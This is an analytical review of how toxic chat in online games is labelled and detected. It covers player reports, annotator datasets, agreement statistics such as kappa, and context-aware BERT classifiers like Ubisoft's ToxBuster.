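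In matches where someone was accused of deliberately helping the enemy, the researchers found that the odds of opponents reporting the accused player were 16 times as high when the word "report" appeared in the chat that both teams could read. If 5% of opposing teams reported without being asked, about 46% would report when asked at those odds. Since players probably ask for help most often when the behaviour is worst, the request itself may explain only part of the difference. Still, several reports from one match may reflect one person's persuasion more than several independent judgements.

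Players also report more after a defeat. The accused had lost more than half of the reported matches, whatever the category. Losers may be looking for someone to blame. Blackburn and Kwak suspect that annoyed teammates accused weak players of feeding on purpose because Riot did not punish players for being unskilled. Kwak and colleagues expected reviewers to correct for this by pardoning accused players more often after a loss, but reviewers pardoned them less often. Either the reports after defeats were better founded than expected, or the match result, which reviewers could see, influenced their votes.

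Some evidence that does not rely on player reports also links toxicity to losing. Traas (2017), in *The Impact of Toxic Behavior on Match Outcomes in DotA*, identified toxic chat with word rules and found that teams in which a player started the toxic chat won significantly less often. Bias therefore probably does not explain all of the extra reports from losing teams.

The share of abusive-language reports that reviewers pardoned also varied by region, from 9.7% in Western Europe to 14.3% in North America and 17.1% in Korea. Kwak and colleagues attribute the Korean leniency to a gaming culture in which groups turn on their weakest player, so that reviewers sympathise with the person who lost their temper. They did not test this explanation, and the chat itself may have differed between regions. A developer who pools data from the three regions could therefore end up with different labels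 for similar insults.

### Malicious reports and how many succeed

Some players misuse reports to get others punished. In Dota 2, where enough reports automatically muted a player, Blackburn and Kwak found complaints that people were using the system to silence innocent players. Kou and Gui found similar complaints on League of Legends forums after Riot automated its own system in 2014, including accounts of groups of friends who all reported the same person. Reviewing cases only partly protects innocent players, because reviewers can see how many reports there are and are more likely to punish when there are many.

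Even the Tribunal made mistakes of this kind. The Riot designer quoted by Khaw admitted that some neutral or positive players had received undeserved warnings or temporary bans, though he knew of none who had been permanently banned.

According to an announcement quoted by Kou and Gui, the machine-learning model in Riot's automated system drew on player reports, past Tribunal verdicts and "honors", which players give each other for good conduct. To limit the effect of malicious reports, Riot also checked how often each player's earlier reports had proved correct, according to MIT Technology Review. Lin put the false-positive rate at 1 in 5,000. He did not specify whether he meant that 1 in 5,000 penalties was mistaken or that 1 in 5,000 players who behaved acceptably was penalised, and the second would allow far more mistakes.

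A reporter's track record is useful because players report for mixed reasons. Yin, Shen and Xiao (2026) surveyed 98 players and interviewed 19 for *I Don't Have Faith in the Developers to Use My Feedback*. Players reported both to improve the community and to get revenge, and many doubted that reporting achieved much. A report made for revenge can still be accurate, but players who have lost faith in the system may stop reporting, and the publisher then loses their labels.

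Recent figures from Xbox suggest that a single player report is an unreliable label. Xbox received 39 million player reports in 2025, of which 3.7 million (9.6%) led to action, according to GamesBeat's *Xbox parsed 14.8B pieces of content, according to 2025 Transparency Report* (2026). The rest were not necessarily false, since some may have been duplicates or lacked evidence. The figures also cover content other than chat, such as images and names. Pure Xbox's *Xbox Reveals Safety Data For 2025* (2026) reports that 1.7 million of the actions were for spam, compared with 371,000 for bullying and harassment and 225,000 for hateful conduct. The Tribunal punished more than 80% of accused players, but only after each had received hundreds of reports.

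The mix of reports also depends on the filter already in place, because players cannot report messages that never reach them. Xbox (2026) attributes a 90% fall in complaints about spam messages in one year to better automatic blocking. A classifier trained only on the newer complaints would have far fewer examples of spam to learn from.

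## Training labels from human annotators

Researchers have people read the chat and label each line according to written guidelines, because player reports and Tribunal verdicts do not show which lines were abusive. A classifier trained on these labels learns to imitate the annotators, including any mistakes they often make.

Much of the research on game chat uses four sets of labels. The largest, which Yang and colleagues made at Ubisoft, covers chat from Rainbow Six Siege and For Honor. Weld, Huang and colleagues (2021) labelled Dota 2 chat for *CONDA*. For *GameTox*, Naseem, Shiwakoti and colleagues (2025) collected 53,000 messages from World of Tanks and labelled those they classed as English. Schurger-Foy and colleagues, from Caltech and EPFL, labelled chat from Dota 2 and Modern Warfare III.

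| | Ubisoft | CONDA | GameTox | Caltech and EPFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled lines | 194,983 | 44,869 | 42,963 | 12,645 |
| Categories | eight toxic, one acceptable | explicit toxicity, implicit toxicity, action, other | five toxic, one acceptable | toxic, acceptable |
| Earlier chat shown | whole match so far | current conversation | none mentioned | whole match so far |
| Annotators | three per line | six in a trial, then gamers only | one per line after training | one, plus a second for 20 matches per game |
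| Toxic lines | 32% (Siege), 21% (For Honor) | 20% | 19% | about 5% (Dota 2), 9% (Modern Warfare III) |
| Reported agreement | 0.54, 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.77, 0.66 |

In tests, Schurger-Foy and colleagues' best Dota 2 classifier flagged 71% of the toxic messages and 17% of the acceptable ones, and 17% of its flags were correct. These results imply that about 5% of the messages were toxic, a figure the paper does not report.

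### Choosing the matches

A random sample of matches shows how common abuse is but contains few examples of its rare forms. Yang and colleagues obtained 1,039 threats and 565 extremist lines from the two games by oversampling busy and reported matches, whereas GameTox has 53 threats and 23 extremist lines. Naseem and colleagues point out that games often suppress such messages, so researchers may never see them.

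Spam accounts for most of the difference in the share of toxic lines between Siege and For Honor. It makes up 36% of the toxic lines in Siege and 11% in For Honor, and without it the toxic shares are 20% and 19%. The higher share in Siege therefore does not show that its players are more abusive. A classifier tested on a set that oversamples toxic chat will look more precise than it would be in ordinary matches.

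The Modern Warfare III labels cover talkative players, since everyone in the chosen matches had sent at least three messages in the match and 50 during the week. Both Dota 2 sets contain only messages that everyone in the match could read, so they exclude team-only messages. In League of Legends, most reports came from the reported player's teammates. If Dota 2 players behave similarly, the two sets leave out much of the abuse that players consider worth reporting.

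Having few examples of a category also makes test results unstable. In a 2026 competition to build the best classifier for GameTox, the organisers ranked entries by macro F1. *PSK@EEUCA 2026* (Pulipaka, 2026), which describes the entry that came fourth with a score of 0.623, reports that the test data contained only eight threats and three extremist lines. Pulipaka's classifier found all three extremist lines but wrongly flagged one other line as extremist. Without that mistake, it would have scored about 0.647 and beaten the third-placed entry, which scored 0.644.

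Pulipaka also saw one system's score fall from 0.67 on the validation data, which competitors used to tune their classifiers, to 0.47 on the test data. Pulipaka suspects that the labels in the two sets follow different patterns, but with so few rare lines, chance could explain part of the fall.

### Writing the rules

Annotation guidelines must cover many specific cases, and a rule about one common word can affect the labels more than the general definition does. In CONDA, a message is explicitly toxic if it openly insults or humiliates others, or tries to drive them out of the conversation or the game. It is implicitly toxic if the insult is clear only from context, as with sarcasm. The "action" label covers harmless requests, such as asking to pause the game, and "other" covers the rest, including self-mockery and swearing not aimed at anyone.

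After a trial round, the annotators agreed that "ez", as in "ggez", would generally count as implicit toxicity. "Ez" occurs 1,932 times in the roughly 2,900 implicitly toxic messages, so this decision accounts for up to two thirds of the category. If the annotators had treated "ez" as non-toxic, the toxic share of the whole set could have fallen from 20% to about 15%. A word list could find most of the messages in this category, although it was meant for insults that only context reveals.

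The annotators for the Caltech and EPFL dataset did not label taunts about skill as toxic unless the taunts were constant. This probably explains much of why 5% of messages in that dataset are labeled toxic, compared with 20% in CONDA, even though both datasets come from public Dota 2 chat.

The GameTox guidelines use nearly the same definitions as Ubisoft's but apply them broadly. Their examples of "other offensive" text include "give up", "another rigged game" and "FFS" (a profane expression of exasperation). Their examples of extremism are "nazis" and "muslim", although the word "muslim" alone doesn't fit the definition, which covers extremist views, recruitment and repeated sharing of political or religious beliefs. Because the category has only 23 lines, even a few such labels could teach a classifier to treat the name of a religion as a sign of extremism.

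### What the annotators saw

Players often split a sentence over several messages. Weld and colleagues joined consecutive messages from one player, so "easiest", "game" and "of my life" became a single item. This makes a taunt easier to recognise, but a filter that acts before messages appear would have to classify "easiest" alone.

When Yang and colleagues tested ToxBuster on CONDA, they split the messages again into separate lines. Every line from an implicitly toxic message inherited that label, so even the line "game" would count as toxic if annotators had labelled its message implicitly toxic. A line from an explicitly toxic message counted as toxic only if it contained a word from CONDA's list of toxic words. The share of toxic lines rose from 20% to 24%, although nobody re-annotated the messages.

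CONDA also divides each match into conversations, starting a new one after 60 seconds of silence. In the invented match, P2's "nice one" comes 92 seconds after the previous line, so an annotator who saw only the current conversation would read it without any earlier chat.

Game events, which the chat log lacks, can help annotators interpret a message. For *Identifying toxic behaviour in online games*, a thesis on the shooter Team Fortress 2, Schrottenbacher let annotators look up the game events from the 20 seconds before each message, so they could check whether someone had just died. Schrottenbacher rejected full match recordings because they would have taken too long to watch.

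Some information can also bias annotators. Yang and colleagues did not show annotators which players had been reported, so they could not simply repeat the reporters' judgement. Yang and colleagues also replaced players' names with numbers, according to *ToxBuster* (Yang, Maricar and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper on the same data. This protected players' privacy but made insults that played on someone's name harder to recognise.

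### Word labels made from lists

Ubisoft's annotators marked toxic words by hand. For CONDA and GameTox, a program instead looked up each word in lists and gave it the matching category. CONDA's list of toxic words contains "dead" and "hook", which in Dota 2 usually refers to an attack that drags an opponent closer. GameTox's list has 21,094 entries, including "battle" and "nie", the Polish word for "no" or "not".

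Classifiers reproduce the word labels made from lists almost perfectly, with a best F1 score of 0.99 on both datasets. Weld and colleagues attribute these high scores to patterns in the labels that are easy to learn. The labels that people gave to whole messages are harder to predict, and the best scores on CONDA are 0.87 for explicit toxicity and 0.77 for implicit toxicity.

A word score of 0.99 therefore shows only that the classifier has learned the word list, which a simple lookup could apply without mistakes. The score also falls when the classifier correctly treats a listed word as harmless, such as "battle" in a game about tank battles.

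### Merging the judgements

When several people label the same line, someone has to turn their answers into one label. Yang and colleagues kept only the words that the annotators' highlights had in common, then took a majority vote on the category. If no category had a majority, the most severe one won. The table shows how this works for three invented lines:

| Annotator A | Annotator B | Annotator C | Final label |
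|---|---|---|---|
| acceptable | acceptable | hate | acceptable |
| insult | insult | hate | insult |
| acceptable | insult | hate | hate |

The last line gets the category that one annotator chose, even though the other two rejected it. This rule reduces the risk of missing serious abuse, but it also puts some of the most disputed lines in the most serious categories.

Keeping only the words that every annotator highlighted can also remove what makes a phrase insulting. If one annotator highlights "go back to the kitchen", another "back to the kitchen" and a third "kitchen", only "kitchen" keeps the label. The classifier then has to learn from the surrounding words when "kitchen" is part of an insult.

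GameTox's five annotators divided the messages equally and corrected labels that ChatGPT had suggested, so each message had only one annotator's label. Naseem and colleagues write that they removed duplicates, but Pulipaka found that 40% of the training messages in the competition were exact copies of others. Guragain, Estecha Garitagoitia and colleagues (2026), in *thaulab@EEUCA 2026*, found 340 repeated messages with inconsistent labels, which account for 7,416 lines, or 17.3% of the training data.

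That percentage exaggerates the problem because it includes all 2,703 lines that consist of "gg" ("good game"), 99.9% of which have the same label. Inconsistent labels for other messages are more worrying. Annotators labelled "wtf" offensive 77% of the time and non-toxic 22% of the time. They labelled "ffs" non-toxic in about nine of 55 cases, although the guidelines list it as an example of offensive text.

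Guragain and colleagues attribute the conflicting labels to players typing the same words in different situations. This could be right only if the annotators knew the situation, but Naseem and colleagues do not mention showing them earlier messages. More likely, the annotators had different standards or sometimes contradicted themselves.

### Measuring agreement

If annotators often disagree, a classifier cannot match all of them, and its test score depends partly on whose labels it is compared with. Researchers therefore report how well the annotators agreed. Suppose two people label 1,000 lines. Both call 150 toxic, and both call 750 acceptable. They disagree on the other 100, and each calls 50 of these toxic. Their raw agreement is 900 of 1,000, or 0.90.

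Some of this agreement would occur by chance. Each annotator called 200 lines toxic, or 20%. If both had assigned their labels at random at that rate, both would have said "toxic" for 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of the lines and "acceptable" for 0.80 × 0.80 = 64%. The expected chance agreement is therefore 0.68. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the annotators achieved:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.69

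This version for two people is Cohen's kappa. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups.

Kappa is criticized because it depends heavily on how common each category is. To address this, Chen, Faris and colleagues (2009) compare ordinary kappa with a prevalence-adjusted version in *Measuring agreement of administrative data with chart data*, a study of hospital records. For two categories, the adjusted version sets chance agreement at 0.5, so its value in the example is 2 × 0.90 − 1 = 0.80. The next table keeps the 100 disagreements but changes how many lines both people call toxic.

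| Both say toxic | Both say acceptable | Raw agreement | Kappa | Prevalence-adjusted kappa | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 450 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 750 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 880 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.29 |

The last column measures agreement on toxic lines alone. It is twice the number of lines that both annotators call toxic, divided by that doubled number plus the number of lines they disagree on. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* recommends reporting positive agreement because high overall agreement can hide poor agreement on a rare category. In the bottom row, the two annotators rarely agree on which lines are toxic, yet the prevalence-adjusted figure is still 0.80.

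The rarity of toxic messages affects how to interpret annotator agreement on the labels from Caltech and EPFL. Schurger-Foy and colleagues report prevalence-adjusted kappas of 0.77 for Dota 2 and 0.66 for Modern Warfare III and call both satisfactory. The Dota 2 figure corresponds to 89% raw agreement. If the main annotator marked 5% of the messages toxic, a second annotator who marked everything acceptable without reading it would have agreed on 95%, for a prevalence-adjusted kappa of 0.90, which is higher than the real second annotator's 0.77.

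If the 20 Dota 2 matches that both annotators labelled were typical, ordinary kappa could not have exceeded about 0.43, and the limit for Modern Warfare III is similar. The matches may have been more toxic than average, so kappa could have been higher. Still, the reported figures are weak evidence that the two annotators recognised the same abuse.

Ubisoft's figures of 0.54 and 0.47 are Fleiss' kappas for three annotators choosing among nine categories. Two annotators who both consider a line toxic still count as disagreeing if one labels it hate and the other offensive text. The annotators said they often found such choices hard. Their agreement on whether a line was toxic may therefore have been better than 0.54 suggests.

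The two Ubisoft figures are also hard to compare. Annotators can recognise spam, such as a string of random letters, more easily than a veiled insult, and spam makes up 12% of the lines in Siege but 2% in For Honor. Yang, Maricar and colleagues also report different figures within Siege, 0.50 for a group of nine annotators and 0.56 for a group of 30.

GameTox's kappa of 0.91 comes from the last phase of a three-phase training process. The five annotators first labelled 500 messages with a kappa of 0.78. After the researchers clarified the guidelines, the annotators labelled 1,500 more. In the last phase, they discussed their remaining conflicts as a group while labelling another 500, and their kappa rose to 0.91. This shows that they could agree on those messages, but not how consistently each of them labelled thousands of others alone. The conflicting labels for "wtf" and "ffs" suggest that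 their standards varied.

Training can greatly increase agreement between annotators. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) examines communities around otome games, which are romance games mainly for women. Two experienced players labelled whom each toxic message targeted, and their agreement (kappa) rose from 0.40 to 0.84 during the pilot phase. Some of their early disagreement probably came from unclear rules. But two people who keep discussing examples may also adopt each other's habits, which would raise agreement without improving the labels.

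Even game experts can disagree about toxicity. For *Toxicity in Twitch Chats* (2026), three game researchers independently judged 100 messages from livestreams. Their average kappa was 0.55 for whether a message was toxic and 0.32 for the type of toxicity. An automatic system had labelled half the messages toxic, and kappa tends to be higher in such a balanced sample than in one where toxicity is rare.

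These agreement scores don't show whether GameTox, Caltech, EPFL or Ubisoft has the best labels. The researchers used different formulas and numbers of categories, their datasets had different shares of toxic lines, and GameTox's annotators had talked to each other. A fair comparison would need the same annotators to label samples from all four sets independently.

### Noise or real differences

A majority vote treats the minority's answer as a mistake. This is reasonable when an annotator misreads a line or clicks the wrong category. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) recounts how researchers came to doubt that such errors cause most disagreement. It cites Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who asked people whether one sentence follows from another and found that the disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings.

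*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) makes the same argument about abusive language, using social-media posts that annotators had labelled hateful, offensive or normal. The annotators had also highlighted the words that justified their choice. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap in highlighted words averaged 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same label. Those who disagreed had apparently noticed the same words but differed on when offensive language becomes hateful.

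This makes careless reading an unlikely explanation, though some annotators may have misunderstood the categories. The data contain no information about who the annotators were, so they cannot be used to tell whether annotators differed by social group or only as individuals.

*The Consensus Trap* (2026) raises the strongest objection to majority votes, arguing that they discriminate against minorities and usually favour a Western, white and male perspective. Suppose that ten players, two of them women, judge the line "go back to the kitchen". Both women and one man call it toxic, but the other seven men do not, so the majority label is non-toxic. If a researcher instead picked three of the ten at random, the line would get a toxic majority only about 18% of the time. Either way, the final label would not show that the players' judgements split largely by gender.

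How often groups differ in this way is less clear. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compares five sets of ratings. In a large set of toxicity ratings, agreement between annotators was only 0.27, where 1 is perfect, and their backgrounds, especially age, helped predict their ratings. In a set of content safety ratings, agreement was slightly lower, at 0.24, but background predicted little. Low agreement alone therefore doesn't prove that social groups see abuse differently.

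Some disagreements also disappear on inspection. *ToxiREX* (2026) distinguishes errors, cases in which several answers were correct, and cases that followed from an earlier disagreement. For example, two people who disagree on whether a line is toxic will also disagree on its type. Only the remaining cases need to count as real differences of opinion. This sorting is slow because people have to re-examine every conflict and sometimes discuss it.

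*Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, considers a single label for each item appropriate when guidelines prescribe one interpretation, but counterproductive when researchers want to capture the range of opinion. Disagreements between annotators were settled by simple majority in 48 of the surveyed datasets and by bringing in additional annotators in 27, while nine left out disputed items.

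Labels for game chat can be used both to enforce a publisher's rules and to record how players react to messages. If a publisher bans certain words, each message has one correct label under that ban, and an annotator who ignores the ban has made a mistake. But under the engagement-based definition of Schurger-Foy and colleagues, players may react differently to the same message, so one annotator's label cannot show how many players it would put off.

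A publisher can apply one rule to everyone and still keep each annotator's vote. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, describe a shift towards classifiers that model disagreement. A simple version predicts the share of annotators who would call a line toxic, so the publisher can treat contested lines more cautiously than clear ones. With three votes per line, this share is a rough estimate, and it reflects only the views of the people who were asked. But the separate votes take up little storage, and nobody can recover them from a merged label.

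### The annotators and their work

Yang and colleagues recruited annotators through social media. Annotators had to be adults, live in North American time zones, have advanced English, and have played the game against other people for at least 16 hours in the past year. Half belonged to at least one marginalised group, but the researchers found it hard to recruit women.

Requiring 16 hours of play a year admits occasional players but excludes anyone who quit more than a year ago. Steinkuehler's survey found that women and people who play less are more likely to withdraw after harassment, so the annotators may not include some of the people whom abuse affects most. A pilot test also removed candidates who did not share the common definition of toxicity. The majority vote then removed many minority opinions, so the labels probably reflect a narrower range of opinion than the annotators held.

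CONDA's annotators were volunteers from universities, and Weld and colleagues considered only their gaming experience, not their age, gender or origin. In the trial round, agreement among the four gamers reached a kappa of 0.785, compared with 0.755 for the whole group of six. The researchers concluded that the two non-gamers did not understand the slang well enough, so they let only gamers label the full set. The conclusion is plausible, but the difference is small and depends on two people. Gamers may also agree because they share a habit of excusing insults.

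There is slight evidence that players get used to toxicity. In Schrottenbacher's thesis, annotators who played more hours rated matches as less toxic, with a correlation of −0.45. But only 14 people filled out the survey, and friends and family had helped with the annotation.

More than half of the datasets in *Web(er) of Hate* do not report any annotator demographics. Without this information, nobody can check whether one group's answers dominate the labels.

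Labelling takes a lot of time. Ubisoft's dataset required about 585,000 judgements, which would take more than 800 hours at an assumed five seconds each. In the first session, nine people judged an average of 20,000 lines each, of which about 6,000 were toxic or spam. Schrottenbacher planned to have 4,000 matches labelled but managed only 687. About 126 of those matches had two labels, and the two labels differed in 27% of cases.

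Annotation also exposes people to thousands of insults. Yang and colleagues warned annotators about the content and let them work at their own pace with as many breaks as they needed. Naseem and colleagues paid the standard local rate. Weld and colleagues told their volunteers that they could leave if the chat made them uncomfortable. This protects volunteers, but the labels may then come from the people whom abuse bothers least.

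## Transformer classifiers that read the preceding conversation

Ubisoft's annotators could read all the earlier chat in a match before judging a line. A classifier that receives only the current line has less information than the annotators whose labels it learns from. Several newer systems therefore add earlier lines to the input, along with who sent them and who could read them.

Most of these systems are transformers, neural networks that represent each word based on the words around it. A widely used one is BERT, which Google trained to predict hidden words in general text. Developers can then fine-tune BERT, or train it further on labelled examples of their own task. Ubisoft's ToxBuster is a version of BERT fine-tuned on game chat.

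### How ToxBuster processes a line

Yang and colleagues illustrate the input with five lines of chat from an invented match. Orange and Grape are on one team, and Apple and Banana are on the other.

| Line | Sender | Audience | Text | Player number | Team number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apple | Team | Hf | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | Banana | All | Hf | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | Grape | Team | Which site? | 1 | 0 |
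| 4 | Orange | Team | A | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Orange | All | Glhf | 0 | 0 |

To classify line 5, the program first collects the earlier lines. The researchers tried four versions of this history:

| History | Whose messages it contains | Lines used for line 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | the sender's | 4 |
| Team | the sender's and teammates' | 3, 4 |
| Global | the same, plus opponents' messages to everyone | 2, 3, 4 |
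| Moderator | everyone's, including opponents' team-only messages | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

Only the moderator history contains a line that Orange could not have read, because Apple sent line 1 to Apple's own team.

With the global history, the program joins lines 2, 3 and 4 with separators and adds line 5 as the text to classify. BERT reads text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, and accepts at most 512 of them. If the chat is too long, the program drops the oldest lines first. A line in the Siege dataset averages 3.2 words, so it takes at least four tokens with its separator, and 512 tokens hold up to about 120 lines. The average match has 69 lines. Slang takes more tokens because BERT splits unfamiliar words, but most matches probably still fit.

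BERT represents each token as a long list of numbers. It normally adds together one list for the token itself and one for its position in the text. ToxBuster adds three more:

input = token + position + team + audience + player

The network learns all these numbers during training. For every token in "Glhf", the last three lists stand for "team 0", "all" and "player 0". For "Which site?", they stand for "team 0", "team only" and "player 1".

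The player numbers depend on who sent the current line, and that sender is always 0. In a match of five against five, ToxBuster numbers teammates from 1 and opponents from 5, starting with whoever typed most recently. If Banana wrote line 6, Banana would become player 0 and Orange player 5. ToxBuster can therefore use what a person typed earlier in the match, but it cannot learn that a particular account is usually abusive.

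The sums then pass through the network's layers. In each layer, the network updates every token's representation with information from the other tokens, calculating how much weight to give each one. In principle, this lets ToxBuster represent "nice one" differently after a teammate's apology than after a teammate's boast. After the last layer, ToxBuster predicts one of the nine categories for each token of the current line.

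During training, Yang, Maricar and colleagues ignore the network's mistakes on earlier lines and count only those on the current line. Each line serves as the current line in turn, so the network still learns from all the labels. Training took about seven hours on a GeForce RTX 2080, a gaming graphics card.

### How much the history helped

Yang and colleagues retrained the classifier on Siege chat with different inputs to measure what each one contributed. The scores are averages over five runs, weighted by the size of each category.

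| Input | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current line only | 77.2 | 77.9 | 77.4 |
| Personal history | 79.1 | 79.8 | 78.9 |
| Team history | 80.5 | 80.1 | 81.3 |
| Global history | 81.6 | 82.2 | 81.7 |
| Moderator history | 81.9 | 81.5 | 81.7 |
| Global history and speaker data | 83.0 | 83.6 | 83.3 |

The F1 score for the team history must be wrong. A category's F1 score never exceeds the average of its precision and recall, so the weighted F1 cannot exceed 80.3 here. Given that limit, adding teammates' lines to the personal history raised F1 by at most 1.4 points, and adding opponents' public lines raised it by at least 1.4 more. Opponents' team-only lines made no difference, which makes sense because the sender could not have been replying to them.

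The player number was the most helpful piece of speaker data, raising F1 from 81.7 to 82.4. Adding the audience raised it to 82.2, and the team number alone had almost no effect. The researchers also tried writing the same facts as text before each line, but F1 reached only 82.1 with all three. They suspect that the network learns more easily when every token carries the information.

However, differences of a few tenths are not reliable, because global history without speaker data scored 82.1 instead of 81.7 in a separate experiment by Yang, Maricar and colleagues.

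That experiment also varied the maximum input length. F1 was 77.1 with 64 tokens, 78.9 with 128, 81.4 with 256 and 82.1 with 512. Surprisingly, ToxBuster did no better with 64 tokens than with no history, even though 64 tokens can hold the current line and up to about 14 earlier ones. If history helped mainly by showing what a player was replying to, the most recent lines should have helped most.

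One possible explanation is that a longer history shows whether a match has turned hostile. Another is that it could help identify spam, since Ubisoft's definition includes repeating similar words. Spam makes up over a third of the toxic lines in Siege, and the full system gained more over the basic one there (5.9 points) than in For Honor (3.2 points), where spam is rarer. But a player's own earlier lines should be enough to reveal repetition, and the personal history added only 1.5 points.

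The test might also have favoured long histories. Yang and colleagues divided their data at random into training, validation and test sets, but they do not say whether they kept all the lines of a match in the same set. If they did not, the history of a test line could contain lines that the network had trained on, and a longer history would contain more of them.

Missing history accounts for few of the remaining errors. Of 100 toxic lines that ToxBuster missed, Yang and colleagues found that 65 contained misspellings, 25 contained implicit racism, ageism or sexism, and only five were toxic because of the context. A misspelled insult breaks into different fragments from the correct spelling, so the network may not connect the two. The simple letter-set rule from the DotA study would have caught some of these misspellings.

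Other lines can't be classified reliably without facts that the chat does not contain. On a map with a kitchen, the sexist line from the invented match could be an instruction to defend a room. Ubisoft's *Large Language Models for Toxicity Detection* (2025) reports that ToxBuster now moderates chat in some of the company's games, and that its developers are working to make it recognise "go to the kitchen" as strategy.

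### Comparison with off-the-shelf detectors

Yang and colleagues compared ToxBuster with three existing tools: CleanSpeak, which uses keywords and patterns, Google's Perspective, and Detoxify. These are the scores they published for Siege:

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleanSpeak | 67 | 29 | 40 |
| Perspective | 75 | 24 | 37 |
| Detoxify | 63 | 30 | 40 |
| ToxBuster, current line only | 77 | 78 | 77 |
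| ToxBuster, full version | 83 | 84 | 83 |

ToxBuster's scores and those of the existing tools measure different things, so its almost threefold lead in recall does not mean that it finds almost three times as many toxic lines. The existing tools' scores are consistent with a test on the toxic lines alone, since each F1 score is the harmonic mean of the precision and recall beside it. ToxBuster's scores are averages over all nine categories, including the acceptable lines, which make up 68% of the data and are the easiest to classify. A program that never flagged anything would have a weighted recall of 68%, more than twice CleanSpeak's score.

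Yang, Maricar and colleagues present the ToxBuster figures as results for deciding whether a line is toxic, but the later paper and Ubisoft's article describe the same figures as averages over the categories. The results for individual categories support the later description.

Those results also allow a fairer comparison. ToxBuster passed 91.85% of the acceptable lines, and 88.32% of everything it passed was acceptable. In 1,000 Siege lines with the same mix as the dataset, it would therefore have passed 624 of the 679 acceptable lines and about 707 lines in total, including 83 toxic ones:

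| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 238 | 83 | 321 |
| Acceptable | 55 | 624 | 679 |

This gives a precision of 81% and a recall of 74%. The published averages fit better if about 74% of the items were acceptable, so the percentages may refer to words instead of lines. In that case, precision would be 74% and recall 65%. Either way, ToxBuster finds more than twice as many toxic items as the existing tools, but it may be no more precise than Perspective.

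The tools were also at a disadvantage because none of them had been trained on Siege chat, while ToxBuster had been trained on lines from the same collection as the test. The researchers used a fixed threshold of 0.7 for Perspective, and a lower one would have raised its recall and probably reduced its precision. They also excluded about 13% of the lines from Perspective's results because it did not support their language. The comparison is useful to a publisher choosing between a ready-made tool and a custom one, but it shows little about how much chat history helps, because ToxBuster was already far ahead when it read only the current line.

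The results on news comments show how misleading the averages can be. ToxBuster has an F1 score of 95 on these comments and Detoxify has 73, although Detoxify had also trained on this collection. Only 8% of the comments are toxic, so a program that never flagged anything would have a weighted F1 of 88, 15 points above Detoxify's.

In the Dota 2 data, Perspective found 1% of the toxic lines, and only 11% of its flags were correct. Since 24% of the lines were toxic, flagging lines at random would have been about twice as precise. Yang and colleagues attribute the low scores to slang and short messages. That explanation seems insufficient, because about 70% of the toxic lines contain a word from CONDA's list of toxic words, and many of those words are ordinary insults or profanity. The labels may have been matched to the wrong text.

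### Weighted and macro averages

Yang, Tullo and Rabbany (2025), in *Unified Game Moderation*, trained a version of ToxBuster for several games. On one game, its weighted F1 was 82%, but its macro F1, which gives rare categories as much weight as common ones, was 45%.

The earlier results for Siege show how such a gap arises:

| Category | Labelled lines | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 64,937 | 90 |
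| Spam | 11,127 | 81 |
| Insults and flaming | 8,824 | 56 |
| Hate and harassment | 5,482 | 60 |
| Other offensive text | 3,117 | 46 |
| Endangerment of minors | 625 | 33 |
| Threats | 618 | 26 |
| Scams and advertising | 456 | 50 |
| Extremism | 392 | 46 |

The published table lists scores of 50 for insults and 56 for scams, but these do not match their precision and recall, so the two values were probably swapped. The mean of the nine scores is 54, far below the headline figure of 83. Acceptable chat and spam make up 80% of the lines and account for most of the weighted score.

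ToxBuster recognises extremism better than threats, though it had fewer examples of extremism, so rarity alone does not determine how well it recognises a category. Yang and colleagues suggest that extremist messages and scams use distinctive language, whereas threats share many words with hate and other offensive text. Confusing a threat with hate lowers the scores for both categories, but it does less harm than passing the message as acceptable, because the system still flags the message.

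The choice of average can change which model seems best. When Yang, Tullo and Rabbany compared transformers on one game, BERT had the highest macro F1, 43.3 against 42.0 for the newer DeBERTa. DeBERTa had the higher weighted F1, 82.5 against 82.0. The macro scores varied by two or three points between runs, so neither model was clearly better. DistilBERT, which is about 40% smaller than BERT, lost about two points of macro F1 and half a point of weighted F1. For a publisher that checks every line, the lower running cost might be worth that loss.

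Their BERT model also ignores capital letters, so it cannot distinguish "noob" from a shouted "NOOB".

### When more conversation does not help

In earlier research on online comments, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (*Toxicity Detection*, 2020) tried several ways of giving classifiers the previous comment and the discussion title, and found no evidence that this context improved them. They suggest that comments whose toxicity depends on context were too rare in their data to make a difference.

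If such comments are rare in training data, a classifier also learns little from that data about using context. To study them directly, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues had annotators label 10,000 posts both with and without the previous post for *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021). They then trained models to predict which posts would be labeled differently when annotators saw the previous post. A publisher could use such a model to show moderators the earlier messages only when they are likely to matter, saving reading time.

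Context can also make a message seem less toxic. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) found that when annotators corrected a label after seeing the conversation, they usually changed it from toxic to non-toxic, because the surrounding conversation was mostly positive or neutral. But the paper cites a study of 250 comments in which context changed 5% of the labels, mostly from non-toxic to toxic. A game classifier that reads the conversation could therefore raise fewer false alarms, catch more abuse, or both.

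Reading the preceding conversation should help classifiers more with game chat than with comments, since at least half of the toxic messages that Schurger-Foy and colleagues studied in each game were toxic only in context. The researchers used RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT, and tried to compensate for having only about 100 labelled matches.

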